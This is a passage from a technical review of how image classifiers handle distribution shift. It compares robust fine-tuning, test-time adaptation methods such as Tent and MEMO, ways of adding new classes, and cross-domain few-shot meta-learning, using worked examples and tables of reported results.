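| SAFT | | | 72.7% | 61.3% |

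The untuned scores differ between the two halves, probably because the groups worded the class prompts for CLIP differently. Comparisons are therefore safest within each half.

Full fine-tuning on all of ImageNet raised accuracy by 12 points on standard pictures and lowered it by 6 on shifted ones. Among the shifted sets, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 70.4% on ImageNet-V2, a near copy of ImageNet, but fell from 50.1% to 35.2% on ImageNet-A. WiSE-FT beat the untuned network by about five points on shifted pictures and did slightly better than full fine-tuning on standard ones.

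These results also show that the theory of feature distortion is incomplete. WiSE-FT starts fine-tuning from the zero-shot network, whose last layer is built from the class descriptions and already works. Accuracy on shifted pictures still fell, so a bad initial last layer cannot be the only cause of the drop. With 16 pictures per class, probing first was two points less accurate on shifted pictures than full fine-tuning, probably because it replaced the last layer built from descriptions with one learned from very few pictures.

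### Sparse updates and later methods

SAFT, short for sparse adaptation for fine-tuning, changes only 0.1% of the weights, about 150,000 of the 150 million in this CLIP network. Before fine-tuning, it computes the gradient for every weight, averaged over the tuning pictures, and selects the weights with the largest averages. It freezes the rest. Surgical fine-tuning also freezes most of the network, but it picks a block of neighbouring layers, whereas SAFT's weights can be anywhere.

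In the table, SAFT scores 0.7 points higher than WiSE-FT on shifted pictures and 1.2 points lower on standard ones, so neither is clearly better. Nguyen and colleagues also tuned CLIP on half the classes of 11 datasets and tested it on the other half, giving it only the names of those classes. Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the untuned classes from 74.2% to 71.2%, while SAFT raised it slightly to 74.8%.

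Xiao and colleagues keep the features themselves close to the original. Their program estimates which patches of a training picture contribute most to the predicted class, which usually means the main object, and replaces them with patches from another picture. The tuned network must still classify the intact picture correctly, and on the altered one it must produce nearly the same features as the original network did:

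$$\ell\big(g(f(x)),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|f_{\text{original}}(x_{\text{altered}})-f(x_{\text{altered}})\big\|^2$$

Here f computes the features and g is the last layer. Suppose every butterfly of one species in the tuning data sits on a flower. A network that has learned to rely on flowers would still produce butterfly-like features with the butterfly removed, and the second term penalises this.

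On a smaller CLIP network, full fine-tuning scored 44.2% on five shifted test sets. Adding the second term, which trains the network to imitate the original one, raised this to 51.3% without altering the pictures. Also altering the pictures, to break the link between object and surroundings, raised it to 53.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating the original network.

Keeping a network close to its pre-trained weights during fine-tuning helps only if the pre-trained network is already good at the task. In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) make this point about Mixout, an older method that keeps resetting randomly chosen weights to their pre-trained values. On iWildCam, zero-shot accuracy is poor, so these resets hold the network back. Their version, GMixout, trains one random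 subset of weights for many steps while keeping the others at a running average of the tuned weights, rather than at their pre-trained values. It then adds the result to the average and draws a new subset. They report that, across five benchmarks, GMixout did better than Mixout, averaging several tuned networks, and strong methods that update few weights.

They also fine-tuned CLIP on DomainNet's sketches and tested it on photographs, paintings and clip art. None of the earlier robust fine-tuning methods they tried beat the untuned network there. A team that needs to classify images in all of those styles but has labels for only one might do better not to fine-tune such a network.

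Fine-tuning can also make a network more robust. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) uses a language model to list visible parts of each class, such as a bird's wings and long beak, and a segmentation program to find those parts in each picture. Tuning then rewards the classifier for basing its decision on these regions and penalises it for using anything else. A further term keeps its predictions close to those it made before tuning. The method used only 1,500 ImageNet pictures, three for each of 500 classes.

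Across four networks, average accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 7.3 points for the classes used in tuning and by 8.0 points for the other classes. On ObjectNet, the gains were 6.1 and 6.5 points. Gains on drawings were smaller, which makes sense because drawings have little background to mislead a classifier. Most of the benefit remains without the named parts. With one of the networks, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 16.1% to 24.1% when tuning used the dataset's reference outlines of whole objects, and to 26.1% when it used the parts that the program had marked. The size of that gain is uncertain, since Elisha and colleagues give figures between 24.1% and 27.8% for the same network and method in different tables. The untuned CLIP network scored 50.1% on ImageNet-A, far above all of these figures, so the breadth of pre-training matters more here than the method of tuning.

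### When is a loss elsewhere worth accepting?

Suppose that tuning on foggy pictures gains g points of accuracy in fog and loses l points in clear weather. If a share p of future photographs is foggy, overall accuracy changes by pg − (1 − p)l, so tuning pays when

$$p>\frac{l}{g+l}$$

With g = 20 and l = 5, the threshold is 5/25, or 20%. The tuned network loses 2.5 points overall if one photograph in ten is foggy, and gains 5 points if four in ten are.

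The same rule applies to CLIP. Full fine-tuning on all of ImageNet gained 12.4 points on standard pictures and lost 5.8 on shifted ones, so it raises overall accuracy if standard pictures make up more than about 32% of the total. WiSE-FT gained on both, so it raises overall accuracy whatever the share.

The rule gives all mistakes equal weight. If a mistake in clear weather matters three times as much, perhaps because the rare species come out then, l is multiplied by three and the threshold in the first example rises from 20% to 15/35, or about 43%. Any loss on classes missing from the tuning pictures also belongs in l, since tuning can make a network forget them.

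The threshold is also sensitive to errors in l, and measuring l requires labelled pictures from clear weather as well as from fog. If the measured loss of 5 points could be off by 4 points either way, the threshold could be anywhere between 5% and 31%. A hundred labelled pictures would be too few to determine it precisely.

If the camera can reliably distinguish fog from clear weather, the team can avoid the trade-off by keeping both networks and using the tuned one only in fog. With a method like SAFT, the second network needs little extra storage because the team has to save only the changed weights and their positions.

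### The five papers cited for fine-tuning's advantage

Millar and colleagues cite five papers for their statement that fine-tuning commonly outperforms generalisation in real-world evaluations, but none of them compares target fine-tuning with a generalisation method. Three are the studies by Andreassen and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues, and Wiles and colleagues. The other two are *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) and *In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020).

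| Paper | What it compares | Labelled target examples |
|---|---|---|
| Andreassen and colleagues | Pre-trained and randomly initialised networks during tuning | None |
| Kumar and colleagues | Full fine-tuning, linear probing, and probing first | None |
| Salman and colleagues | Two kinds of pre-training, each followed by fine-tuning | Plentiful, for both sides |
| Wiles and colleagues | 19 ways of training, including generalisation methods | A few in some tests, for every method |
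| Xie and colleagues | Ways of using extra information about each input | None, but many unlabelled target inputs |

Kumar and colleagues' main result even counts against the claim, since full fine-tuning did worse than a more cautious method under large shifts. Wiles and colleagues do test generalisation methods, but they compare them with plain training, pre-training and augmentation.

Salman and colleagues come closest to target fine-tuning, because they tune networks on labelled pictures from 12 new tasks, such as telling apart models of aircraft. They ask which starting point is better. One kind of network had ordinary ImageNet training. The other had *adversarial* training, which minimises the loss after the worst possible small change δ to each picture:

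$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Adversarial training lowers a network's accuracy on ImageNet itself, but it can help on new tasks. When Salman and colleagues trained only a new last layer for each of 12 tasks, the adversarially trained networks beat the ordinary ones on every task, by about five points on average. When they fine-tuned every layer, the average lead shrank to less than one point. On the aircraft task, for example, the adversarially trained network scored 44.2% and the ordinary one 38.5% with only a new last layer, compared with 86.3% and 86.2% after full fine-tuning. The starting point therefore mattered little with enough labels. Both kinds of network received the same labels, so this is evidence about how to prepare a network for fine-tuning, not about whether to fine-tune it or use a generalisation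 method instead.

In one task, Xie and colleagues trained a network to identify cropland in satellite images. They had labels for some regions but none for the regions where they wanted to use the network. Extra information, such as climate data, was easy to obtain for all regions. Using it as an additional input improved accuracy in the labelled regions but could lower it elsewhere, because the relation between climate and crops may change. Pre-training the network to predict the extra information from the image helped in the unlabelled regions but did less well in the labelled ones.

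In-N-Out combines the two in three steps. It trains a first network with the extra inputs and uses it to label more images from the familiar regions. It then pre-trains a second network to predict the extra information on unlabelled images from all regions. Finally, it fine-tunes the second network on the real and generated labels. On the two satellite tasks, this raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points in familiar regions and 2 to 3 points in unfamiliar ones, compared with ignoring the extra information. In-N-Out is a form of unsupervised domain adaptation, because the pre-training needed unlabelled images from the unfamiliar regions to improve accuracy there, and the fine-tuning uses no labels from those regions.

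## What can be done when the new data have no labels?

A camera at the river bank may take thousands of photographs before anybody labels one. Test-time adaptation uses those photographs to update the network while it is in use. It needs a substitute for the correct labels, and the choice of substitute determines which shifts it can correct.

### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

The simplest method leaves all the trained weights alone. Many image networks, including ResNet-50, contain *batch normalisation* layers, which rescale each feature x in two steps:

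$$\bar x=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad x'=\gamma\bar x+\beta$$

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are trained weights. A deployed network normally keeps the μ and σ of its source data. Test-time normalisation replaces them with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of target images.

This can undo uniform fog. In the earlier example, fog reduced a filter's response to the edge of an animal from 150 to 60. Suppose the filter's responses in clear pictures have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 50. After normalisation with these statistics, the clear edge becomes 150/50, or 3, but the foggy edge becomes only 60/50, or 1.2. Because fog shrinks all the filter's responses by the same factor, their standard deviation falls to 20, and with the new statistics the foggy edge becomes 60/20, or 3.

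On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, Wang and colleagues found that new statistics alone cut the error rate from 40.8% to 17.3%. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) reports a smaller gain for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, where accuracy rose from 18.2% to 31.7%. But accuracy on images with defocus blur fell from 17.9% to 15.1%, perhaps because rescaling cannot restore detail that blur has removed.

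Normalisation can also erase useful information. Suppose a stripe feature averages 8 on zebras and 2 over the whole source data. If a herd fills the batch, the new mean is 8, and after subtraction the average zebra no longer stands out as striped. Camera traps often produce such batches because they take pictures in bursts. A cautious version of the method mixes the old and new statistics. *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) adapts to one picture at a time and gives that picture's statistics a weight of 1/17.

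### Minimising entropy

Tent, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds a training objective. The entropy of a prediction measures how undecided the network is:

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

where p_c is the probability it gives to class c. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Networks tend to be right more often when their entropy is low, so Tent lowers it. For each batch, the program

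1. computes new normalisation statistics and classifies the pictures,
2. calculates how the average entropy depends on γ and β,
3. adjusts γ and β, less than 1% of the network's weights, before the next batch arrives.

Adapting a network to lower the average entropy of its predictions can help or harm. Suppose a network classifies animals as hyenas or jackals, and gives "hyena" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the picture's score. Three foggy pictures have scores of 1.5, 1.5 and −0.2, so the network calls the first two hyenas with 82% confidence and the third a jackal with 55% confidence. Suppose also that adaptation can only add the same number b to every score. Raising b from 0 to 1 lowers the average entropy from 0.55 to 0.39, and the network now calls all three animals hyenas. This corrects a mistake if the third animal is a hyena, but introduces one if it is a jackal.

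If all three animals are hyenas, accuracy has risen from two thirds to 100%. If all three are jackals, it has fallen from one third to zero, and the network is more confident in its mistakes. The update is the same in both cases because the objective contains no labels. Raising b further would bring the entropy arbitrarily close to zero by making the network classify every picture as a hyena.

On ImageNet-C, averaged over all severities, Tent had an error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for normalisation alone. Later methods do better. At the highest severity, Sreeram and colleagues measured 42.9% accuracy for Tent and 49.1% for CMF, which repeatedly combines the adapted weights with a slowly changing copy of the source-trained weights.

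CMF's result is surprisingly close to that of fine-tuning with labels. Full fine-tuning by Lee and colleagues reached 50.7% on the same corruptions at the same severity, using 5,000 labelled pictures per corruption. CMF used no labels, though it processed about 50,000 pictures per corruption. The tests also differ in other ways, but they suggest that labels add little against a pure data shift when unlabelled pictures are plentiful.

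In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) found that adapting a network only to pictures it initially misclassified still raised its accuracy on separate pictures by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when it adapted to all the pictures. They were testing the usual explanation for Tent's success, that confident, correct predictions guide the uncertain ones. They also found that entropy minimisation gathers the pictures' features into tighter clusters. At first these clusters stay close to those of the training classes, and accuracy rises. After many updates they drift away, and accuracy falls even though the clusters keep tightening.

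### Agreement between altered copies

MEMO adapts a network using only one unlabelled picture. It makes several randomly altered copies, for example by rotating the picture or changing its colours, and averages the network's predictions for them. It then updates all the weights once to lower the entropy of that average, and classifies the original picture with the updated network.

Lowering the entropy of the average prediction also encourages the copies' predictions to agree. If the network is 90% sure of a hyena in one copy and 90% sure of a jackal in another, each prediction has an entropy of 0.33. Their average is evenly split and has an entropy of 0.69, so MEMO treats the disagreement as uncertainty. MEMO does not penalise copies for agreeing on the wrong animal.

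With an ordinary ResNet-50, MEMO lowered the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 69.9%, but mixing in the picture's own normalisation statistics accounted for 5.3 of those 6.8 points. Agreement between the copies' predictions also mattered less than the method's design suggests. With a robust vision transformer, minimising each copy's entropy separately lowered the error from 49.4% to 41.2%, while MEMO lowered it to 40.6%. MEMO is also slow. With 64 copies, it took almost a second per picture on a graphics processor, about 39 times as long as adjusting the statistics alone.

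### Collapse in the experiments of Lee and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues restored the original weights after every picture. Lee and colleagues compared this with continuous updating, in which each picture's changes carry over to the next, and also tried using MEMO to update only parts of the network. They tested a ResNet-26 on ten CIFAR-10-C corruptions and a vision transformer on 14 ImageNet-C corruptions, all at the highest severity. The table gives average accuracy.

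| Layers updated | CIFAR-10-C, reset each time | CIFAR-10-C, continuous | ImageNet-C, reset each time | ImageNet-C, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 67.8% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| All | 71.7% | 69.7% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| First layer | 69.0% | 75.4% | 46.6% | 46.4% |
| First block (first two on CIFAR-10-C) | 69.0% | 75.3% | 46.7% | 49.0% |
| Last layer | 67.9% | 67.8% | 46.5% | 46.5% |

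Continuously updating the whole transformer ruined its performance within 2,000 pictures per corruption. Lee and colleagues attribute the decline under full updating to distorted pre-trained features. Zhang and colleagues had seen the likely end point in preliminary tests, where a continuously updated network tended to give every picture the same label with full confidence. Each update makes the network more confident in its current answer, right or wrong, and the next update starts from the result.

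Resetting prevents this accumulation but also discards anything useful the network has learned. Updating only the first layer on CIFAR-10-C gained 7.6 points without resetting and 1.2 with it. The first layer can learn to compensate for a corruption that all the pictures share, while the frozen later layers limit the damage from wrong answers. Tuning early layers also worked best on corrupted pictures when labels were available.

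Adaptation can lower accuracy even when most of the network is frozen. On foggy ImageNet-C pictures, continuously updating the transformer's first layer lowered accuracy from 55.2% to 46.5%, while updating its first block raised it slightly, to 55.8%. Lee and colleagues did not tune their settings on ImageNet-C but used those that Zhang and colleagues had chosen for resetting the network after each picture. A smaller learning rate might have delayed the collapse. On CIFAR-10-C, Lee and colleagues chose settings using 1,000 corrupted test pictures, presumably by accuracy, so those results probably depended on some target labels.

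### Long streams and periodic resets

Short tests can miss a slow collapse. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) defines collapse as accuracy falling below that of the unadapted network, and tests methods on streams of 7.5 million images in which one ImageNet-C corruption gradually replaces another while the overall difficulty stays constant. The table shows results for ResNet-50 at three levels of difficulty.

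| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New normalisation statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb (periodic reset) | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

To prevent collapse, CoTTA resets a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at each step, but it still collapsed. EATA skips uncertain pictures and penalises changes from the original weights. Like EATA, RDumb lowers entropy selectively, but it also resets the whole network to its original weights every 1,000 batches. Normalisation alone cannot collapse gradually, because it carries nothing over between batches.

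*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that accuracy drops sharply after each scheduled reset and that no single interval is likely to suit every case. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset only when predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than they have recently been. They restore the layers nearest the output first, and restore more layers when the concentration is greater. Added to a strong existing method, ROID, this raised accuracy on the hard streams from 12.5% to 22.2%, compared with 15.4% for periodic resets. On the easy streams, the gain was only 1.5 points.

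Without labels, a program cannot distinguish a collapsing network from a real run of one species, such as a wildebeest migration. Lim and colleagues argue that a reset is useful in either case, because a one-sided batch would make the network worse. In their tests, presenting the pictures in runs of the same class lowered their method's score by less than half a point.

The published rankings vary between studies more than a single table can show. Press and colleagues reported 8.7% for EATA on the hard streams, but Lim and colleagues got 0.8% when they reran it, so EATA would count as collapsed in only one of the two studies.

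Most camera traps would never reach RDumb's first reset, which comes after 64,000 pictures. The camera-trap dataset in *WILDS* averages about 630 pictures per camera, or about ten batches of 64. A team using such cameras is more likely to have too few pictures than to see its model slowly collapse.

### Small samples, mixed weather and deadlines

*BoTTA* (Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh, 2025) tested conditions closer to those on a small device. The network adapts to a limited set of stored pictures, then stays frozen while it classifies new ones. On CIFAR-10-C pictures with heavy noise, a ResNet-26 had 26.9% accuracy before adaptation, and Tent did not improve this with 512 pictures or fewer. The best method, SHOT, groups pictures by their features, gives each group a provisional label and trains on those labels. It raised accuracy to 37.1% with 128 pictures and about 74% with 8,192.

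After adapting to 128 pictures, SHOT scored 45.3% on those same pictures, eight points more than on new ones. Many studies report only the score on the pictures used for adaptation, which overstates how well methods that adapt to small samples work on new pictures.

Missing classes did less harm than one might expect. SHOT reached 57.4% over all ten classes after adapting to about 1,900 pictures from only two of them, probably because noise affects every class similarly. Mixed conditions did more harm, as no method improved accuracy significantly when the stored CIFAR-10-C pictures contained several corruptions, and SHOT often lowered it. The same problem would arise with a camera that stores foggy, snowy and clear pictures together.

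On a Raspberry Pi 4B, a small single-board computer, SHOT's peak memory use was only 8% higher than the unadapted network's, so memory was not the main obstacle.

Time can matter more. Sreeram and colleagues ran adaptation on a graphics processor while batches arrived as fast as the unadapted network could classify them. In the last column, every missed picture counts as wrong.

| Method | Accuracy with unlimited time | Time per batch, relative to no adaptation | Accuracy at full speed |
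|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.2% | 1.0 | 18.2% |
| New normalisation statistics only | 31.7% | 1.1 | 30.8% |
| Tent | 42.9% | 2.5 | 16.6% |
| CMF | 49.1% | 4.1 | 11.5% |

This ranking matters more for continuous video than for a camera trap, which usually has time between animals. Another of their tests is relevant to any device that adapts briefly and then stops to save power. When they allowed only one second of extra computing, five of the six methods that update weights fell to 0.1% accuracy once frozen, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. These five had replaced the source statistics with estimates from too few batches. The sixth, a version of SHOT, kept the source statistics and stayed at 32.2%.

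### Choosing settings without labels

*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) found that final accuracy depended crucially on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, for every model and method it studied. Adapting the normalisation weights worked best for convolutional networks, while adapting all weights worked best for vision transformers. Without labels, a team can't compare the accuracy of these options directly. Choosing the option whose predictions have the lowest entropy is unreliable, because a collapsed network can also have almost zero entropy.

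Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, compared ways of choosing the settings of test-time adaptation methods. Choosing them without test labels worked reasonably well in most cases, but the only consistently good approaches used some supervision, either a few labelled target images or the pre-training data. A team that labels a hundred images to tune its adaptation method could also fine-tune on them.

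### Which shifts can unlabelled pictures reveal?

Most of the successes above involve corruptions, which are input-level shifts. The pictures in a batch share a change in appearance, and the network can estimate that change without identifying what they show. Some changes of style are also input-level shifts. On ImageNet-R, a collection of art and other renditions, Tent lowered ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 57.7%.

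The photographs in ImageNet-A share no such change, only the fact that ordinary networks misclassify them. With Zhang and colleagues' robust transformer, Tent raised the error on ImageNet-A from 73.9% to 82.1%. MEMO lowered the original error to 69.8%, but averaging the predictions for altered copies of each image, without updating the network, did slightly better at 68.9%.

The network also needs to be reasonably accurate before it is adapted. Wang and colleagues used Tent to adapt a classifier of photographed house numbers to handwritten digits, and its error fell from 18.2% to 10.0%. When they adapted a classifier of handwritten digits to house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. A method that also trained on the labelled source data reached an error of 38.7%.

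Without labels, no method can detect a change in how pictures relate to labels if the pictures stay the same. In Lee and colleagues' task with renumbered CIFAR-10 classes, a method that uses no labels receives the same input before and after the change, so it produces the same network. Every class gets a new number, so a network that classifies 95% of pictures correctly under the old numbering can classify at most 5% correctly under the new one.

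Spurious correlations are a less extreme case, because the pictures do change. In the coloured digits, colour and shape agree less often in the test environment than in training. A program could detect this without labels, but it could not determine which of the two had become unreliable. A network that relies on colour is as confident as before, since each picture is still clearly red or green, and Tent would make it more confident in a rule that is now right only 10% of the time. Twenty labelled pictures would reveal the problem, because the network would get about two right instead of the 17 expected from its training accuracy.

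## What happens when classes are added or removed?

Suppose porcupines begin to pass the river-bank camera, but the network has no output for that species. It will misclassify every porcupine, even if it works equally well at every site, so invariance to the environment cannot help. If porcupines appear in 10% of the photographs, accuracy cannot exceed 90%.

The simplest response to new classes is to reject unfamiliar inputs, for example when their features lie far from those of every known class. This requires no examples of the new classes, but it doesn't identify them, and it also rejects some inputs from known classes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 photographs show new species, and the rule rejects 80% of these and 5% of the rest. It sets aside 16 photographs of new species and 49 of familiar ones. A person looking for examples of new species to label can check these 65 photographs much faster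 than all 1,000.

With a zero-shot classifier such as CLIP, a team can add a class by writing a description, such as "a photo of a porcupine", without any labelled photographs. An older approach trains a network to recognise attributes such as quills and hooves, then looks up which species has the attributes it detects. With a few labelled photographs, the team can compare new pictures with the average features of each class, or add an output for the new class and retrain the last layer or the whole network.

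### A prototype example

The average of a class's features is its *prototype*. Let f(x) be the features of picture x. With N labelled pictures of class k, the prototype and the prediction are

$$c_k=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(x_j),\qquad \hat y=\arg\min_k\|f(x)-c_k\|^2$$

Suppose the network computes two features that roughly measure stripes and body size. Zebras average (8, 7) and hyenas (2, 4). Three labelled porcupine photographs have features (6, 1), (7, 2) and (5, 3), so the porcupine prototype is (6, 2).

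| New photograph | Features | Squared distance to zebra | To hyena | To porcupine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porcupine | (6, 3) | 20 | 17 | 1 |
| Hyena in poor light | (4.5, 3) | 28.25 | 7.25 | 3.25 |

Before the team adds the porcupine prototype, the classifier labels the porcupine a hyena. A rule that rejects any picture with a squared distance above 15 from every prototype would reject the porcupine and still accept the hyena. After the team adds the prototype, the classifier labels the porcupine correctly but also labels the hyena a porcupine. A new class can therefore cause errors on an old one even when no weight in the network changes.

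Expanding the squared distance shows how prototypes relate to an ordinary last layer:

$$-\|f-c_k\|^2=2c_k\cdot f-\|c_k\|^2-\|f\|^2$$

The final term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the choice. Adding a prototype is the same as adding an output with weights 2c_k and a constant of −‖c_k‖². For the porcupine, these are (12, 4) and −40. The aim of training the last layer is to find better values, but three photographs provide little information for doing so.

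### Naming a class from text

*Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares zero-shot CLIP with CLIP tuned on a few examples. Its test draws 600 small tasks from each of ten datasets, with 2 to 15 classes per task and at most ten labelled pictures per class. The table shows four of the datasets. The last column gives results for CLIP's image network alone, which does not use the class names.

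| Dataset | Zero-shot | Tuned, with class names | Tuned, image network only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects and animals) | 92.9% | 94.9% | 88.0% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 64.4% | 88.5% | 87.6% |
| Quick Draw (simple drawings) | 57.4% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Fungi (species of mushroom) | 38.7% | 54.8% | 58.9% |

For everyday objects, class names alone worked better than a few labelled pictures without names. For mushrooms, a few labels raised accuracy by 16 points, and using the names made the tuned classifier worse. Luo and colleagues attribute this to words in the names that were rare in CLIP's training data. A camera-trap team can therefore expect a common name such as "porcupine" to help more than the Latin name of an obscure rodent.

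Tuning can also make a model worse at recognising classes that are later added by name. When Luo and colleagues tuned CLIP on some of a dataset's classes and tested it on the others, every method they tried scored below zero-shot CLIP on average. SAFT, the sparse method of Nguyen and colleagues, avoided such a loss in their own test.

### The cross-domain few-shot benchmark

Few-shot meta-learning prepares a network to learn new classes from a handful of examples. Few-shot methods hold out classes during training, whereas MLDG and MetaReg hold out environments and keep the list of classes fixed. Training consists of *episodes*, small tasks with perhaps five classes and five labelled pictures of each. Prototypical networks learn features that allow a new picture to be classified by its nearest class average. Matching networks classify a new picture by combining the labels of the labelled pictures,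 with more weight for similar ones. MAML learns starting weights that can be fine-tuned to a new task in a few training steps.

In *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2019), Guo, Codella and colleagues tested what happens when both the classes and the type of image change. They trained small networks (ResNet-10) on miniImageNet, a set of ordinary photographs, some by meta-learning and others by ordinary supervised training. Each network then had to learn five new classes from crop-disease photographs, satellite images, pictures of skin lesions or chest X-rays, with 5, 20 or 50 labelled images per class. Every method received the same labelled target images, which makes the comparison fairer than most between fine-tuning and generalisation methods.

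The table gives accuracies with five labelled images per class, averaged over 600 tasks, and then the overall average. Guessing would score 20%.

| Method | Crop disease | Satellite | Skin | X-ray | Average over 5, 20 and 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features, new classifier | 69.7% | 58.0% | 37.9% | 21.8% | 54.0% |
| MAML | 78.1% | 71.7% | 40.1% | 23.5% | Incomplete |
| Prototypical networks | 79.7% | 73.3% | 39.6% | 24.1% | 59.8% |
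| Ordinary training, new classifier on frozen features | 87.5% | 75.7% | 43.6% | 25.4% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary training, full fine-tuning | 89.3% | 79.1% | 48.1% | 26.0% | 67.2% |

Fine-tuning beat the best meta-learner, prototypical networks, by 7.4 points overall. More than half of that lead was present with frozen features, so that part came from how the networks were prepared and which classifier they used. Guo and colleagues suggest that meta-learning had fitted the networks too closely to the kind of tasks in miniImageNet. Matching networks averaged 50.2%, less than random features.

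Two summary figures published by Guo and colleagues exaggerate the gap between meta-learning and fine-tuning. They report that meta-learning trails simple fine-tuning by 12.8%, which appears to be a relative difference, because tuning the last layer scored 67.4% and meta-learning 59.8%, a gap of 7.6 percentage points. They also report an average of 38.8% for MAML, but this counts four tests as zero because MAML ran out of memory with 50 images per class. On the eight tests it completed, MAML averaged 58.1%, the same as prototypical networks, while full fine-tuning averaged 64.5%.

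No method did well on X-rays. Even with 50 labelled images per class, full fine-tuning reached only 35.5%. Labels helped far more when the source network already had useful features.

### Replies from meta-learning researchers

Most of the replies added fine-tuning to meta-learning. *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Meta Fine-Tuning* (2020) used a version of MAML to prepare the model for fine-tuning, and combined this with data augmentation and several models. It reports a 6.51% improvement on the benchmark. But its analysis found that this preparation helped most on images similar to the source data, and that simple fine-tuning with augmentation worked better on very different images.

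*Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification via Adversarial Task Augmentation* (2021) makes the practice tasks harder, and *Adversarial Feature Augmentation for Cross-domain Few-shot Classification* (2022) alters the features during practice. Both papers then fine-tune the meta-learned network and an ordinary one on the same target examples, and report that the meta-learned network does better. These results support using meta-learning to prepare a network for fine-tuning rather than to replace fine-tuning.

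The variety of the training data also matters. *Is Pre-training Truly Better Than Meta-Learning?* (2023) compared ordinary pre-training with MAML, using the same network design and optimiser and training both until they stopped improving. On average, pre-training did better when the data had little variety, and MAML did better when they had a lot. The differences were small, averaging less than 0.2 standard deviations. But mixed data can also hurt MAML. In *RotoGBML*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) report that MAML's accuracy on a bird dataset fell from 75.8% to 54.3% when the tasks came from different distributions, which they attribute to conflicting gradients.

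Other comparisons depend on the benchmark. *Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark* (2021) combined a popular meta-learning test with a popular transfer-learning test, and found that methods competitive on the first struggled to beat fine-tuning on the second. *Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images* (2021) later reported a meta-learner that scored 73.9% on the meta-learning test, where a fine-tuned network called BiT scored 71.5%, but 51.4% on the transfer-learning test, where BiT scored 64.3%. The two used different network designs, so these gaps can't be attributed to the training method alone. In *Meta-Album* (2023), fine-tuning beat MAML and matching networks, but it beat prototypical networks only narrowly, and only when there was a single labelled picture per class and the domain changed.

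A weak baseline can make meta-learning look much better than it is. Jiang, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Meta Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extended MAML with a penalty on differences between tasks' gradients. With five examples per class, their method scored 57.3% when trained on miniImageNet and tested on birds, compared with 53.0% for MAML and 32.7% for fine-tuning. But fine-tuning scored only 32.1% when the new classes also came from miniImageNet, where MAML scored 60.9%. The fine-tuned network was evidently poor even without the shift to birds, so its result on birds is weak evidence about the effect of that shift.

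Fifty, Duan and colleagues avoid fine-tuning in *Context-Aware Meta-Learning* (2023). They freeze a pre-trained feature extractor and train a second network to classify an unlabelled picture using labelled examples. A user can then add a class by supplying examples of it, without changing any weights. On 8 of 11 benchmarks, this matched or beat the best earlier method, which had been trained on those benchmarks. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that new classes require fine-tuning, although the method still needs labelled examples of them.

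### Why a network forgets old classes

The few-shot tests above ask a network to choose among new classes only. A camera-trap network must recognise porcupines without losing zebras. Let z_k be the network's score for class k and p_k the probability it gives that class. The usual classification loss has the gradient

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial z_k}=\begin{cases}p_k-1&\text{if }k\text{ is the right class}\\p_k&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

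Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient. If the team adds a porcupine output and trains only on porcupine photographs, each update therefore pushes the porcupine score up and all the others down. Suppose a clear zebra photograph scores 4 for zebra and 0 for porcupine. If training raises the porcupine output's constant by 3 and lowers the zebra output's by 2, the scores become 3 for porcupine and 2 for zebra, so the network classifies the zebra as a porcupine. The loss doesn't reflect this mistake because the new training data contains no zebras. Updates to earlier layers can cause further errors by changing the features that the zebra output uses. If the team later adds a third species in the same way, the network may start to misclassify porcupines too.

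*Rehearsal* reduces forgetting by mixing stored examples of old classes into the new training data. Millar and colleagues describe LifeLearner, a small-device system that saves space by storing compressed outputs from a middle layer instead of pictures. Rehearsal is impossible if nobody kept the old data. *Reviving In-domain Fine-tuning Methods for Source-Free Cross-domain Few-shot Learning* (2026) studies this setting, where only a pre-trained network and a few target examples are available.

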